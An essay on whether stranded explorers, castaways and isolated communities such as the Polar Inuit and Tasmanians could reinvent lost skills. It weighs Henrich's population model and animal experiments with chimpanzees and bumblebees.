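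The seasons make learning slow. A beginner who reaches November without autumn skins has to wait most of a year for another chance at them, and must live through the winter in whatever he has. Other skills can be learned faster. A leaky seam or a smoky lamp is obvious at once, and a person could improve either in a few evenings indoors, but a better lamp is no use until he has caught a seal for fuel.

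Franklin's men had woollen clothing, guns, iron, timber and skilled carpenters, and the ships gave them shelter and stoves while they stayed aboard. When they left, they lacked a steady supply of fresh food. Hunting was getting easier, because in May and June seals lie out on the ice and caribou and birds return to the island. But the men were hauling boats and were probably too weak to range far for game.

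### Whether the island could have fed a hundred more

Boyd and colleagues describe the Central Inuit country as "harsh and unproductive, even by Arctic standards", and inhabited by small groups. They also say that King William Island is rich in animals, and that its main harbour is called Uqsuqtuuq, which means "lots of fat". Both descriptions can be true, because a place may have enough food for fifty people but not for two hundred.

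The explorer and ethnographer Knud Rasmussen counted 259 Netsilik in 1923, spread over a territory much larger than the island. If the population was similar in 1848, Crozier's party of 105 men would have increased it by two-fifths. At 3,500 kilocalories each, the men would have needed about 370,000 a day. A fat ringed seal in winter might provide 150,000, mostly as blubber, so they would have needed roughly two or three seals a day and would have had to eat the blubber. That is a lot for beginners to catch, but not impossible for experts. Central Inuit winter camps on the sea ice sometimes held around a hundred people, who moved when they had thinned out the seals nearby. A hundred men with Netsilik skills would have had an advantage over such a camp, because only some of its people were hunters.

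The coast where the crews landed was a poor place to acquire those skills. In 1859 searchers found one of the expedition's boats at Erebus Bay, still full of equipment. The Inuit prized wood and metal, so few of them probably passed that way in the eleven years the boat had lain there. Farther south the men did meet people. In 1869 Inuit witnesses told the American explorer Charles Francis Hall that the families at Washington Bay had given the sailors some seal meat and left the next morning. A few families could not feed dozens of starving strangers for more than a meal or two without starving as well, though readers have sometimes found their departure heartless. Crozier's party would have needed as much food as a whole winter camp, while King, a single exhausted man, could live on his hosts' surplus on Cooper Creek.

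A small party with better guns and Inuit companions could live there. Frederick Schwatka searched the island for Franklin's records in 1879 with three other white men and about a dozen Inuit. They carried a month's food, stayed out for nearly a year and shot more than 500 caribou. The island could probably have fed Crozier's men if they had already known what Schwatka's Inuit companions knew and had split into small groups. It is much harder to believe that it could have fed 105 beginners travelling together, so their deaths do not reliably show what cleverness can achieve.

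Boyd and colleagues use Roald Amundsen as the contrast, and his case shows how quickly an outsider can learn from people who know. The Netsilik taught him to dress, hunt and manage dog sledges. He completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage, and later used the same skills in his race to the South Pole. But he had only six companions, compared with Franklin's 128, and he brought provisions for several years. He also wintered in a harbour whose name means "lots of fat". He would probably have survived two winters aboard his ship, the *Gjøa*, without learning to hunt seals. Netsilik know-how made him a far better polar traveller, but we cannot tell from his case whether it kept him alive.

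### Strain's march through the Darien

Joseph Henrich tells a similar story set in an environment much less harsh for humans. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain of the United States Navy led a party of 27 across the Isthmus of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. He ignored the advice of the local Cuna (now usually spelled Guna) and set off for the Pacific. The men were experienced in rough country, but they soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they could not make a working replacement, or working spears, weirs or canoes. They made themselves sick on poisonous plants and animals, including a toad. Separated groups tried to find each other by firing guns but heard no reply. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes carry farther through forest than gunshots. Six men died before a British survey party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the other 21.

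Henrich asks why men with big brains could not live as foragers in a tropical forest, where their ancestors had supposedly evolved to do just that. Part of the reason is that they had roughly two months and spent them marching. A group that moves every day comes across new plants every day and cannot go back to check yesterday's traps. The men also learned little from the silence after a gunshot, which could mean that the others were far away or dead, or that the sound had not carried.

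Strain's men did find one food by trial. Palm nuts kept most of them alive, although the acid damaged their teeth and the nuts gave them severe constipation. The men did miserably compared with the Cuna. But they were strangers to the forest without a working fishhook, and the loss of six out of 27 does not suggest that individual learning achieved nothing.

### Parties that lived

Some castaways did much better. Two wrecks on the Auckland Islands, about 450 kilometres south of New Zealand, come close to a controlled comparison. François Raynal described one in *Wrecked on a Reef* (1874), and Joan Druett covers both in *Island of the Lost* (2007).

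The schooner *Grafton* went ashore in a southern harbour on 3 January 1864 with five men aboard: Captain Thomas Musgrave, Raynal, who had spent a decade on the Australian goldfields, and three others. They saved some food, tools, sails and a gun, and could strip the hull for materials. Sea lions came up on the beaches and were easy to club. The men also ate birds, mussels and the root of a large-leaved plant, which probably protected them from scurvy. They built a cabin with a stone chimney, using mortar that Raynal made from burnt shells. He also made soap, tanned sealskin for boots, and built a forge with sealskin bellows to turn scrap iron into nails and tools. He could not make a proper auger, so they gave up on building a new vessel and enlarged their dinghy. In July 1865 three of them sailed it to Stewart Island, and Musgrave came back for the other two. All five men survived the ordeal,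 which lasted about twenty months.

The *Invercauld* struck the north-western end of the same island group on 11 May 1864 and broke up quickly. Of the 25 men aboard, 19 reached the shore with a few pounds of biscuit and pork and some matches. A year later a passing ship picked up the three who were still alive. Neither party knew the other was there.

The islands could support people, since a small colony of Māori and Moriori had lived at the northern end until 1856. Druett attributes much of the difference to how the men treated each other. The *Grafton* party elected a leader, shared the work and taught one another in the evenings, while the *Invercauld* survivors fell apart early and left the weak behind. But the *Grafton* men also landed in midsummer and the *Invercauld* men at the start of winter. The *Grafton* party had only five men to feed, compared with nineteen from the *Invercauld*,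 and could salvage plenty of timber, canvas and metal from its wreck. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

Raynal was an improviser of the kind the cognitive-niche account describes, but he already knew that burnt shells give lime, that fat and ashes make soap, and that bark turns a hide into leather. He still had to find out which local materials would work and in what proportions, but he got quick feedback at every step. Mortar, for example, either sets or stays soft. A man who had never heard of soap would have taken much longer to make it.

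Alexander Selkirk, the Scottish sailor often named as the model for Robinson Crusoe, lived alone for four years and four months on one of the Juan Fernández islands, off Chile. He went ashore in 1704 after quarrelling with his captain. Woodes Rogers, whose ship rescued him, described his life there in *A Cruising Voyage Round the World* (1712). Selkirk landed with a gun, some powder, a hatchet, a knife, a kettle and bedding. Spaniards had left goats on the island, and when his powder ran out he learned to run them down on foot. He made fire by rubbing sticks together, built two huts, and beat old iron hoops into knives when his own wore out. Selkirk, whose father worked leather, also sewed goatskin clothes, using a nail as a needle.

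Selkirk's island had warmth, water and food that was easy enough to get, and he could discover his mistakes quickly. Fish upset his bowels, so he stopped eating most of it. Wills could not adjust his diet in this way, because his food harmed him for weeks without an obvious sign. Even on the island, Selkirk could not try things indefinitely, since an accident could kill him. He once chased a goat over a cliff, lay unconscious for about a day, and could then barely crawl home.

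Selkirk's predecessor on the island did something more impressive with fewer supplies. In 1681 English buccaneers left behind a Miskito man from Central America whom they called Will. William Dampier relates in *A New Voyage Round the World* (1697) that when they came back for him in 1684, Will had notched his knife into a saw, cut up his gun barrel, and hammered the pieces into harpoons, hooks and lances. Dampier explained that Will had learned to work hot iron among the English and that his people used the same tools at home. Will could make them from a knife and a useless gun because he had learned the technique from one culture and the designs from another.

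The Arctic case is the most awkward for both sides. In September 1921 Ada Blackjack, a young Iñupiaq woman from Alaska, landed on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, as seamstress to four white men. The explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson had sent the men to claim the island. He had lived off the ice for long periods and thought the Arctic was a friendly place for anyone with a rifle. The party brought stores for about six months. No relief ship got through in 1922, game ran short, and in January 1923 three of the men set out over the ice for Siberia and disappeared. The fourth, Lorne Knight, was sick with scurvy and died in June.

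Blackjack had grown up partly in a mission in Nome. According to Jennifer Niven's *Ada Blackjack* (2003), she could sew skins but had never learned to hunt or trap, and she was afraid of guns and polar bears. Over the following months she taught herself to trap foxes and shoot birds and seals. She also built a lookout to watch for bears and made a small skin boat. She had nursed Knight for five months and been alone for about two more when a ship came in August. Being Inuit had not given her a hunter's know-how, and she worked out much of it by herself. Yet she had watched the men trap and shoot for over a year, she had their rifles and traps, and she could already sew fur, the Inuit skill that would have been hardest to improvise. The white men, two of whom had Arctic experience, had most of the same equipment but did not survive.

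### "To kill seals and eat them"

Several of these people survived without copying the locals, or where there were no locals to copy. A commenter called nkurz used this possibility to argue against Henrich. In *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes a long passage from Henrich's book on cultural evolution about Inuit sealing and its equipment, including antler probes, bear-bone spikes and soapstone lamps. Alexander remarks that it is no surprise stranded explorers couldn't work all this out. In *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019), nkurz replies that explorers don't need to reproduce the method, because their aim is "to kill seals and eat them" and they can use wood and metal from their ship. He adds that the Inuit ate seal raw, so Henrich had invented the need to cook it, and that a writer who is wrong about this shouldn't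 be trusted on the rest.

Alexander answers that he was quoting Henrich directly, so the mistake isn't his own. Another commenter, roystgnr, then points out that the Inuit apparently ate fresh kills raw but cooked some of the meat they brought back to camp. Alexander decides that Henrich simplified to make a point, as Alexander has sometimes done himself, and lets it pass. Both answers concern Henrich's honesty, not whether another way of getting a seal would have worked. A third commenter, John Schilling, comes closest to addressing that question when he says that nobody could invent the full set of high Arctic techniques in one generation. That may be true, but nkurz argues that a castaway doesn't need the full set.

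nkurz is right about the logic. The length of the Inuit recipe measures how hard it would be to reinvent that recipe, and if many other recipes would also keep a person alive, it is easier to find one of them. The Norwegian explorers Fridtjof Nansen and Hjalmar Johansen demonstrated this in the winter of 1895–96, when they were stuck on uninhabited Franz Josef Land. They built a stone hut, roofed it with walrus hide, and lived for some nine months on the bears and walruses they shot, and both gained weight.

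Still, metal and guns from ships did not save everyone who had them. The crew of HMS *Investigator*, one of the ships that went looking for Franklin, spent years in the ice. They had carpenters, iron and guns, and some success in hunting, but they had lost a ton and a half of beef overboard, and their rations shrank. When rescuers reached them in 1853, a medical inspection found only four men in good or fair health. Millar and colleagues think that without rescue they would probably have died, as Franklin's crews did. An iron harpoon kills a seal as well as an antler one, but the hunter still has to find the right breathing hole and wait there without freezing.

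Cooking destroys about a third of the little vitamin C in caribou, so eating fresh kills raw helped prevent scurvy. A sailor who cooked everything he killed would have thought himself sensible while making scurvy more likely, and he could have fallen ill months later without learning why.

Another problem with the objection is that Nansen used rifles, which he did not invent, and had spent a winter among the Inuit of Greenland a few years earlier. His survival shows that one body of cultural know-how can stand in for another, which counts against the view that only local tradition works. But it is poor evidence for the power of an individual learner. Selkirk, who ran after goats once his gunpowder was gone, is better evidence for that, though he was on a warm island.

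### Cases chosen for their endings

The natural experiment that Boyd and colleagues describe requires a flourishing local population, which excludes Selkirk, the *Grafton* party and Nansen, who all survived in uninhabited places. The remaining cases can't easily count against the theory either. It explains deaths by a lack of know-how, and survivors usually had help, because people who live nearby tend to find strangers and either feed them or drive them off. The only clear counterexample would be a party that survived in an inhabited country without contact, and there can't have been many chances to observe one.

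Choosing survivors introduces the opposite bias. Raynal and Selkirk became famous because they returned to tell their stories. A crew that starved on an uninhabited island left at most a few remains and belongings for sealers to find. Nobody has a complete list of stranded parties with their sizes, supplies and fates, so it is impossible to say whether castaways usually fail or how much local teachers help. The sick books that Millar and colleagues used are closer to a fair sample because they cover crews regardless of their fate. But those ships carried years of provisions, so their death rates are weak evidence of how well sailors could live off the land.

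Even a complete list of stranded parties would not separate the causes of their outcomes. Franklin's men lacked Netsilik skills, but they were also too many, too weak and on the wrong coast. The *Invercauld* crew had a worse wreck, a worse season and worse leadership than the *Grafton*'s. Historians cannot test how many of the nineteen men would have lived if they had landed in summer.

A single survivor shows that a stranded person can sometimes feed himself. But none of these people had close to a lifetime to reinvent a culture's whole way of living. Selkirk, who was stranded the longest, had four years and four months, and he had a hatchet, a kettle and goats that other people had brought to the island.

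## Communities that lost skills they had once had

The explorers were newcomers with little time, and many were ill before they had to feed themselves. Boyd and colleagues therefore turn to communities that lost useful tools in their homelands. They regard the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland as the best-documented example. The most disputed example is Tasmania, which Joseph Henrich used to build a mathematical model of how a population loses a skill.

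### The Polar Inuit without kayaks

The Polar Inuit, also called the Inughuit, were a small group living far from anyone else. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, date the group's first meeting with Westerners to 1818, when Captain John Ross sailed up Baffin Bay with a West Greenlander as interpreter. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people, who knew the most. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings, so some of the best tools were probably buried with their makers.

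The American explorers Elisha Kent Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered among the Polar Inuit in 1853 and 1861. They found no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears with which other Inuit caught Arctic char. Polar Inuit snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels of Central Inuit ones. The Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the char that filled the local streams. Boyd and colleagues say that the group's population fell in this period, and that its members remembered the missing tools but could not make them.

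In the 1860s, probably about 1862, a party from Baffin Island led by the shaman Qitdlarssuaq reached the Polar Inuit after a journey of several years. The Polar Inuit took up the tools they had lost at once, and their population began to grow. Around 1900 their kayaks were large and broad like those of Baffin Island, whereas West Greenlanders built small, slim ones. This suggests that they had learned kayak-building from the migrants rather than recovering an older design of their own. Over the next half century their kayaks came to resemble the West Greenland type again.

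The Polar Inuit were still far better at living there than their visitors were. LeMoine and colleagues write that Kane's party, Hayes's party and the remnants of a later expedition all depended for survival on the people of Iita, a settlement with walrus offshore and a huge colony of small seabirds called dovekies. Losing the kayak and the bow made life poorer and perhaps more dangerous, but the community could still feed itself and sometimes a visiting crew.

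### How secure the forty years are

Boyd and colleagues count about forty years without the tools, nearly two generations, but the starting date is doubtful. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2017) re-examines a kayak found in 1921 at Morris Bay, in north-west Greenland, and reports that scholars thought the Polar Inuit had lost kayaks sometime before the nineteenth century. LeMoine and colleagues say only that the loss lay some generations back and was likely related to a massive epidemic. If the kayaks had gone before 1800, an epidemic in the 1820s could not have caused the loss. The community would then have failed to reinvent them for longer than forty years, but by the 1850s hardly anyone would have remembered seeing one. However, radiocarbon dates from the Morris Bay kayak's antler parts are surprisingly recent, so somebody was using kayaks in the region later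 than archaeologists had supposed.

The recovery after 1862 also has more than one possible explanation. Some of the growth came from the migrants' own children, since about 38 per cent of the population a century later could trace part of their ancestry to the migrants. By 1862 the Polar Inuit had also been meeting whalers and explorers for four decades, and Kane had abandoned his ship in the region in 1855. Wood and iron were probably easier to get than in the 1820s, which may be one reason people adopted the migrants' tools so quickly.

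Polar Inuit builders may have returned to the West Greenland design by copying better kayaks they saw, rather than by improving their own through trial and error. Missionaries from West Greenland settled among them in 1909, and a trading station opened the next year.

### What disappeared in Tasmania

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago by walking across a land bridge from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded the bridge and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, lists what the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" by the time Europeans arrived: bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishhooks, tools with handles, fishing spears, barbed spears, fish traps, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. The Tasmanian tool kit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the other side of the strait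 had almost all of these and hundreds more.

The Tasmanians cannot have forgotten tools that mainlanders invented after rising seas cut Tasmania off, but archaeologists have direct evidence that bone tools and fishing declined there. Bone tools appear in Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had gone. Fish bones are common in deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, when fish may have supplied a fifth of the meat people ate, but they disappear by 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors reported that the Tasmanians were astonished to see them catch large numbers of fish and refused to eat any.

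The Tasmanians' loss of warm clothing is an inference. Europeans saw them wearing wallaby skins slung over the shoulders, with grease or ochre on bare skin, while people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks. Wear marks on some old bone tools suggest that people used them to prepare clothing. The Tasmanians' ancestors also lived through the last ice age on the same land, which would have been hard without warm clothes.

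Some archaeologists doubt that early Tasmanians fished. Everett Bassett has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue up to European contact and fish bones do not. A change in the seals' diet or in butchery might explain this, but the end of fishing is a simpler explanation.

### Henrich's model

Rhys Jones, the archaeologist whose work Henrich relied on, described a "slow strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania. Henrich rejects this and assumes that all human groups have the same abilities. In his model, groups lose skills when too few people learn from one another.

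The model follows one skill, such as making nets. Each generation has *N* learners, who each try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most fall short, and the most common result is worse than that person's by an amount *α*, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Results vary around that point with a spread *β*, because people guess, experiment and make different mistakes, so a learner occasionally does better than the person they copied. Henrich describes this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

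The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577*β* above its commonest value, so the average copier falls short of the master by *α* − 0.577*β*. The master, as the best of *N* people, was on average *β* ln *N* better than the rest of that generation, where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N* and grows slowly as *N* grows. Subtracting the loss in copying from the advantage of having a good master gives

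change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill improves when the right-hand side is positive, which requires more learners than the critical number

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

If *α* is eight times *β*, only about one copier in 3,000 surpasses the master, and the critical number *N*\* is about 1,670. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He assumes that men and women learned different crafts, leaves out children and older people unlikely to learn anything new, and arrives at about 800 learners. In a group of that size, someone would surpass the old master in about one generation out of four, and the skill would decline. If *α* were seven times *β*, the critical number would be about 620, and a group of 800 would keep improving.

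Isolation could therefore have ruined hard skills while leaving easy ones intact. This fits the stone tools, which Tasmanians kept making and even refined after they had stopped making bone ones. But each increase of one in the ratio of *α* to *β* multiplies the critical number by about 2.7, and nobody has measured the ratio for a net or a bone point. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure it. Until someone does, the model shows how a small population could lose a hard skill, but not that 800 learners were too few to keep the skills the Tasmanians lost.

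### Do small populations lose complex skills?

The anthropologist Dwight Read criticized the model in 2006. According to Henrich's reply, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), Read thought that the model covered only the imitation of bodily skills, that nobody can find and copy the best person in a whole population, and that Tasmanian bands were too isolated from one another to form one pool of learners. Henrich answered that by "skill" he had always meant knowledge as well. He also said that he had been deliberately generous in assuming that people copy the best, because learners who can reach only a local expert will lose skills faster. As evidence of contact between bands, he pointed out that after Europeans introduced dogs, hunting with them spread rapidly across the island, and that people along the coasts used stone from a quarry 80 kilometres away.

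Read also pointed to small populations that keep very complex technologies, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*. The Netsilik are an obvious test of Henrich's model. Henrich estimated that 4,000 Tasmanians included 800 learners, and the same method would give about fifty learners among Rasmussen's 259 Netsilik. Yet the Netsilik maintained the clothing, harpoons and composite bows that Boyd and colleagues admire. Henrich allows that *N* may be much larger than a single group if its members often meet people from other groups, and Inuit groups did share a great deal across the Arctic. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that testing the model requires finding out who learned from whom, not just how many people there were.

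Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Their simulations showed no link between population size and skill when learners copied only their parents or the most common behaviour, and a link only within a certain range of sizes when learners copied people at random. They cited ethnographic studies in which children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. They also doubted that people whose skill declines must change to something simpler. If a group that has lost skill catches 90 fish a day in its nets instead of 100, it can practise more, eat other things, or accept the smaller catch.

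Henrich had already considered learning from parents in 2004. He found that if only a proportion *p* of learning is from the best person and the rest is from parents, change is slower by the factor *p* but the critical number stays the same. This result depends on his assumption that children copy their parents without any average loss, which is odd in a model about imperfect copying. If children also lose some skill when copying their parents, the critical number may change. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen's group later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They argued that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who does better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. The reply also listed many later models, built on different assumptions, in which larger or better-connected populations accumulate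 more know-how.

The comparative evidence is weaker than the theory. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation for the complexity of tools, and only two supported the population explanation. One of the two, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger farming and herding populations had more tools and more complex ones. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food running out predicts tools better than population density does. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies used census figures for groups that were in constant contact, which may well have hidden a real effect. Laboratory experiments on group size have also given conflicting results. The failures to find an effect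 among hunter-gatherers matter most here, because the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers.

### Losses or sensible choices

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute that Tasmania lost complex skills. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A person could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined ochre, and passed on a large repertoire of songs and stories. Most of these skills are harder to learn than making a bone point, so the pattern is the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

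The objection is strong for bone points. If almost anybody could make one, people did without them for 3,500 years because they had little use for them, and the case is not evidence about the limits of invention. But Henrich had a harder craft in mind. He counts fine bone implements among the difficult tools, and describes the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America, which took fourteen steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood to make.

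Other archaeologists have tried to explain the losses one at a time. Harry Allen argued that giving up fish made sense where seals and fat seabirds were available, and Ron Vanderwal argued that grease and ochre protected people from the weather better than clothes did. Henrich tests such explanations by looking at hunter-gatherers in similar or worse climates. Tierra del Fuego is ten degrees farther south than southern Tasmania and just as windy. Its people also ate seals, birds and shellfish, but they fished with lines, spears and nets, hunted with bows, sewed capes and moccasins, and paddled bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with people to the north. The roughly 5,500 people of the Tiwi islands, off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and their food-getting tools tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest among 23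 hunter-gatherer groups in one survey.

The comparison makes it hard to believe that the Tasmanian climate made fishing and warm clothing pointless, but it does not show that the Tasmanians wanted them back. Henrich thinks that after a few generations without fish, they found the idea of eating it disgusting, as many people do with unfamiliar slimy food. If so, few or none of them would have tried to invent a fishhook in the four thousand years they went without one.

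The loss of canoes is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that the people of the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, useless for fishing and unfit for travel beyond their own islands. Their ancestors must have arrived in something better, and there was no shortage of timber. The nearby Banks Islanders also lost their canoes for a time, but by the mid-nineteenth century people on the largest island were building crude ones again. Henrich doesn't say whether they worked out the method themselves or learned it from visitors, and he admits that Rivers's evidence is not detailed enough to favour any one model.

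### Why nobody brought the skills back

The Polar Inuit are therefore better evidence than the Tasmanians against the idea that a lone inventor can recover lost skills. They knew the country, had decades to do so, and could watch and talk to one another, so their failure cannot be blamed on each person working alone. The community was small, though, with fewer than 300 people even in Robert Peary's time, around 1900.

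However, Boyd and colleagues do not describe anyone trying to build a kayak and failing during those forty years, so there may have been few attempts. A bad kayak can drown its builder in freezing water, and each new attempt needs a frame and a fresh cover of sewn skins. A badly made short bow can break dangerously when drawn. Few attempts and dangerous mistakes might be enough to explain the failure to recover these tools.

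The leister and the entrance tunnel do not fit that explanation so well. A man who remembered a three-pronged spear could have tried out a version in an afternoon at a stream full of char, and lost nothing if it failed. Anyone who built a longer, lower entrance to a snow house could have felt the difference the same night. If the Polar Inuit wanted these things for forty years, being able to test them quickly and safely was not enough to get them back. Alternatively, they may have been busy with walrus and dovekies in summer and not thought a better fish spear worth the trouble.

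In his 2004 account of Tasmania, Henrich sees no reason why people on a cool island, living largely from the sea, could not have had ideas about warmer clothes and fishing gear. In his model, gifted individuals may repeatedly reinvent a lost skill, such as making good fishhooks, but too few people copy it well enough to keep it, and it dies out before it leaves archaeological evidence. This differs from his later claim, made with Boyd and Richerson, that such tools are too complex for any individual to invent.

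## What animals, children and adults invent with no one to copy

Nobody recorded whether a Tasmanian or Polar Inuit inventor ever worked out a lost skill and then failed to pass it on. Experimenters can watch for invention directly. They give people, apes or bees the materials for a skill the subjects have never seen, with nobody to copy, and wait to see whether the skill appears.

### The latent-solution test

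*Ratcheting up the ratchet* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2009) proposed a theory of ape culture that rests on this kind of test. Wild chimpanzee communities have different habits. Some, for instance, crack nuts with stones, while others never do, even with the same nuts and stones within reach. Many primatologists concluded that young chimpanzees copy the technique from their elders. Tennie, Call and Tomasello argued that each ape works it out for itself. They called nut-cracking a latent solution, a behaviour that a naive individual can reinvent without seeing it done, and claimed that ape cultures consist entirely of such behaviours.

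Social learning still plays a large part in this theory, because a young ape learns from other apes where to go and what to handle. A chimpanzee that finds nuts, stones and broken shells lying together is much more likely to start hitting things there than anywhere else. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, explain the idea with a variation on the telephone game. In the usual game, players whisper a sentence down a line and it ends up garbled. In the variation, each player only taps the next one on the shoulder, and a helper standing behind that player whispers the original sentence. All the players end up with nearly the same words. An onlooker would think they had copied one another accurately, but each of them heard the sentence from a helper.

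If even one naive animal in the test produces the behaviour alone, copying is not necessary for it. Wild animals may still usually learn it from others, just as most people could work out a simple knot alone but nearly all of them learned it from somebody. A failure is harder to interpret, because the animal may have lacked the ability, the interest or the time.

Studies of whether primates invent nut-cracking have had mixed results. Tennie and colleagues report that captive primates began cracking nuts in several experiments, although they had probably never seen it done. But Kathelijne Koops and colleagues left nuts and stones for more than a year in the range of a wild chimpanzee community that does not crack nuts. About twenty chimpanzees visited the sites roughly a hundred times and never cracked a nut, according to van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) in *Chimpanzees use social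 information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. Critics replied that the animals may not have wanted the nuts.

### Chimpanzees and a peanut dispenser

Van Leeuwen's team gave a box of peanuts to each of two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, living in large forested enclosures at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get some peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and then let the drawer slide back. About 75 balls lay around each box. After three months no chimpanzee had done this, though they clearly wanted the peanuts, since each group had once broken the lid off its box and eaten them. The boxes stayed in place for another eight months, and keepers, who checked them only now and then, never found a ball inside.

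The researchers then took one adult female from each group indoors for about twenty minutes a day and showed her how the drawer and balls worked. Both learned within eight days. Over the next two months they ran 39 two-hour sessions in each group with the trained female present, and 14 other chimpanzees learned to work the box. Each of the 14 had first been within a metre and a half of at least nine successes. One of them, Rachel, learned after nine and went on to work the box 926 times. Another chimpanzee, Renate, was close by for 406 successes but never worked the box herself.

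Van Leeuwen and colleagues also tested whether the skill had spread according to who had watched whom. They estimated that each success a chimpanzee saw raised its rate of learning by at least 46 per cent of the unaided rate, so one that had seen ten would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none. But their estimate of the share of learning due to watching ranged from 18.5 to 100 per cent. The contrast between eleven months without success and two months with it is more convincing than this analysis, although the researchers had also moved the boxes to the fence beside the indoor quarters and were now handing out the peanuts themselves. The study leaves open whether the learners copied the technique or merely noticed that balls and drawers mattered. The second possibility could fit Tennie's theory.

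Watching does not help chimpanzees with every skill. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* (2023) describes four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary that had the chance to make sharp stone flakes. They made none in six hours by themselves, and none after people had shown them how. The sample was very small, and these chimpanzees watched people, whereas the learners at the peanut box could watch another chimpanzee.

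Sixty-six chimpanzees failed to solve the peanut box over eleven months, which adds up to about sixty chimpanzee-years without a success. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as three successes in sixty chimpanzee-years, or one every twenty years for each animal. At that rate, nearly two-thirds of chimpanzees would solve the box within twenty years, and they can live for more than forty. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, especially since animals lose interest in a box that never gives them food. But the experiment cannot show whether no chimpanzee could invent the skill alone or most would invent it by middle age.

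An earlier experiment was nearly misread in this way. According to the review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (2020), five chimpanzees tested alone worked out only part of a method for modifying a tool. Some members of a group that had no trained demonstrator then discovered the full method. If the researchers had tested only the lone chimpanzees, the full method would have looked like something chimpanzees have to copy.

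The peanut box has therefore not ended the argument over ape culture. Thornton and Mesoudi, in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, reject the assumptions behind the latent-solution approach, including the claim that only humans have cumulative culture. According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025), humans differ from other primates mainly in mechanism and scale, copying more exactly and inventing and spreading new behaviour faster and more often.

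### Bumblebees and a box with two tabs

Researchers can test a short-lived animal for most of its life. A bumblebee forages for about eight days on average before it dies. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box with sugar water under a clear lid. A bee could turn the lid by pushing a red tab, but it first had to push a blue tab out of the way, and it got no reward for that step.

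Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. One bee pushed a blue tab all the way but did not go on to open the box. Bumblebees can open a simpler box on their own. In Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, the box needed only one push, and 13 bees from two colonies opened it without a demonstrator within 12 days.

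The team then paired 15 naive bees with trained ones for 30 to 40 foraging sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of the 15 learned to open the two-tab box and passed a test on their own. They spent at most 13 hours with the boxes, while the colonies without a demonstrator spent 36 or 72. The researchers concede that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. Even so, lack of time is a much weaker explanation for these colonies' failure than it was for the chimpanzees'.

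The trained bees readily pushed the red tab, which gave them sugar, but at first they would not touch the blue one and shoved at the blocked red tab until they gave up. The experimenters had to put a drop of sugar under the blue tab and gradually withdraw it. With this help, bees learned the whole sequence in about two days, and most of them had never seen another bee do it. One bee, C-26, had failed to learn from a demonstrator but succeeded after this training. Bumblebees can therefore learn the two-step solution, but a lone bee gets no reward for the first push and so has no reason to repeat it. The trained bees got that reward only because the experimenters, who already knew the solution, supplied it.

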